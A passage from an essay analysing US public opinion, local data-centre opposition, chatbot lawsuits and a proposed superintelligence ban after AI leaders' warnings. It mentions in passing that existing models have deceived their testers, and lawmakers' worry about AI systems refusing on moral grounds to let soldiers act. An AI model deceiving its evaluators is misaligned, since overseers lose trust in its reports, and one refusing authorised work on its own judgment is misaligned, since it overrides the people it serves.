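Nearly all of the increase in concern came within eight months, the period of the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the statement on extinction. That timing closely fits the argument for reassuring the public. But those were also the first months in which millions of people used ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022. Teachers saw it write essays and illustrators saw other programs imitate their work, so both could tell that something had changed without hearing a warning. The warnings and the products probably both raised concern. Concern then stayed level for three years while warnings continued and products improved a great deal, so neither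 seems to keep raising it steadily.

The effect of the September 2026 warnings is slightly easier to isolate, because ChatGPT was no longer new. In March, 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, 53% did. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Pew found that 63% of people thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to a June article, *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026). AP-NORC asked a similar question in September and found 64%.

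These questions may miss the effect, since people can grow more afraid of superintelligence without changing their minds about the speed of AI or its place in their daily lives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll from the same weeks, points to a quick increase in worry. But if the most widely read warnings so far had frightened the nation, answers to the general questions should have changed a little.

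Over three years of warnings, concern that AI might end humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in the latest figures. Trump's dismissals may have cancelled out the warnings for his supporters, or people may be adopting the view of their own side, as Dan Kahan's readers did with nanotechnology. Either way, people's reactions depend on more than how alarming the warnings are.

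In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About the same share were concerned about human survival, the very thing those leaders had told them to worry about. Some people may think that a businessman who admits his product is dangerous must be understating the danger.

### Data centres, jobs and children

Local opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, has had the clearest success in stopping projects. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, estimated in 2025 that residents had already blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of data centres. In August that year the city council of Tucson, in the Arizona desert, unanimously rejected a very large data centre after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. In November 2026 voters turned down data centres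 in nearly every local ballot measure about them.

Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites Gallup's finding that seven in ten Americans oppose a data centre in their area, and blames that opposition on Silicon Valley's talk of doom. It concludes that China should keep its own pace while Americans obstruct themselves. The poll result is believable, but the explanation fits the record poorly. The groups that Data Center Watch followed complained about electricity bills, water, noise and home values, the same reasons people have fought warehouses and motorways.

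Still, fear of superintelligence could be adding votes to campaigns that began over data centres' water use, though nobody has measured how many. Someone who would tolerate a noisy data centre for a technology they liked may oppose one built for a technology they fear. Senator Bernie Sanders openly linked the two causes in December 2025, when he called for a national halt to data centre construction.

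People across the country worry about jobs, including those with no data centre nearby. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who can picture a line of self-driving lorries going up and down the motorway day and night. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that protecting workers should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control.

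Several parents sued chatbot companies for reasons unrelated to the Singularity. Their teenage children had confided in chatbots and then killed themselves. In late 2025, about a year after the first well-known lawsuit, Character.AI, one of the companies sued, responded to this opposition by stopping under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Around the same time, California passed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk of suicide.

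Members of Congress have equally mixed worries. According to an account posted by the Office of Rep. Min, lawmakers at a quiet gathering worried about fake pornographic images, the climate, federal workers who paste sensitive data into chatbots, and AI systems that might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers kill.

A few people have gone beyond political action. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after it received information about a threat from a man who had been linked to Stop AI, a protest group that says it is committed to non-violence. Stop AI exists because of fear of superintelligence, so this case is connected to the warnings. The crowd that burned an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco in February 2024 was not motivated by that fear.

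### The proposed ban

Sanders next turned to superintelligence itself, and on 3 September 2026 he became the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That month's two essays and Coxon's resignation did not prompt him, because they came later. But his proposal is the clearest link between the leaders' warnings and organised opposition, because he built his case on earlier admissions by the heads of AI companies. He argued that if they acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

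Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the bill three weeks later. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the bill would ban AI that exceeds human thinking across many fields or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it.

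Casar said the bill would not pause every AI system, and he spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. The bill's effect on useful products would depend heavily on its definitions. The ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Existing models have deceived the people testing them, so a strict official might apply that clause to products that hospitals already use. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, praised the bill's sponsors without endorsing the ban.

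Such a bill is still far from becoming law. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, some of which would help the industry grow. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation.

American states have passed far more AI legislation. According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, legislators have introduced AI proposals in all 50 state capitals and passed some in 38. Backlash from technology companies then led California, New York and Colorado to roll back some of their own rules. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 and signed a weaker one in 2025. The 2025 law requires large developers to publish how they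 manage such risks and to report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model.

### Money, use and medicine

The warnings did not drive customers away. According to Mitchell's account of Pew's figures, the share of Americans who use chatbots at least occasionally rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) describes the same survey as showing both overwhelmingly negative opinions and record use. Some people have little choice about using AI because an employer or a search engine presents it to them.

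The warnings did not frighten off investors either. OpenAI was worth about $29 billion in early 2023, before Altman signed the statement on extinction, and $500 billion in October 2025. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters running and was preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting the leading company set the industry's pace, and proposes government rules instead. Investors might have put in even more without the warnings, though a supporter of the promotion view would say that the warnings helped.

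Medicine matters most to the forecast because delays there kill people. The US Food and Drug Administration's list of authorised medical devices that use AI grew from about 690 in October 2023 to more than 1,200 by mid-2025. A regulator under heavy pressure from a frightened public would probably have moved more slowly. But the list only covers what companies may sell, and a hospital whose patients distrust AI might not use the devices.

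Public or professional opposition to AI may sometimes have harmed people. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering psychotherapy by AI, though licensed therapists may still use it for office work. Legislators were worried about chatbots that give dangerous advice to vulnerable people. A few months earlier, researchers at Dartmouth College had tested a carefully supervised therapy chatbot on 210 adults and found that symptoms fell by about half among users with depression. The comparison group was on a waiting list and received no treatment, so the trial cannot show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist. But many people who need a therapist cannot get one, and if later trials confirm the result, the ban will keep some of them from getting treatment that could help them.

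Self-driving taxis are a similar case. Waymo's own researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 57 million miles. In 2025 city councillors in Boston proposed that every driverless car carry a human operator, which would remove most of the reason to run one. The Teamsters union, which represents drivers, supported them. Both disputes resemble those described by Paul Berg and the AI100 report, but neither began with a warning about superintelligence. The first was about patients' safety, and the taxi dispute was mostly about wages.

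Amodei feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still considers an extra year or two of safety research worth having. In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company did this because of its own worries, without being forced by law or protest.

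### Backlash or ordinary politics

A supporter of reassurance can argue that the forecast has come true. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, voters are rejecting the buildings it needs, and a well-known senator wants to ban its most advanced form. The worst may still be to come. Curi reported for Axios in October that AI executives were privately preparing for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. American utilities kept ordering reactors for more than a decade after the government published its first frightening estimate of a nuclear accident, so someone judging the public reaction in 1961 would have called the report harmless.

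The other reading is that people are treating AI as they treat any large industry that affects them. A truck driver who fears for his job and a homeowner who objects to her electricity bill have ordinary grievances and are pursuing them by ordinary means. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Drug makers and airlines already have to meet such standards. Casar made the same comparison when he said that leaving companies to set their own limits is "not how this works in any other industry".

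The interpretations differ more over what to call the events than over the facts. Organised opposition to data centres is certainly a backlash, but the forecast was narrower. It was that warnings about extreme risk would cause the opposition and that useful technology would suffer for it. The first part is weak for the data centres, the chatbot rules and the robotaxis, because the opponents had other reasons, which they stated. The Sanders bill fits the first part well, but it has not yet delayed anything.

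Amram thinks Congress could act in 2027, especially if an accident or another resignation like Coxon's gets wide attention. The details of any law will matter more than the fear behind it. A law that stops companies from training the largest models but leaves an approved cancer scanner alone would not cause the feared loss, even if every member who voted for it did so out of fear.
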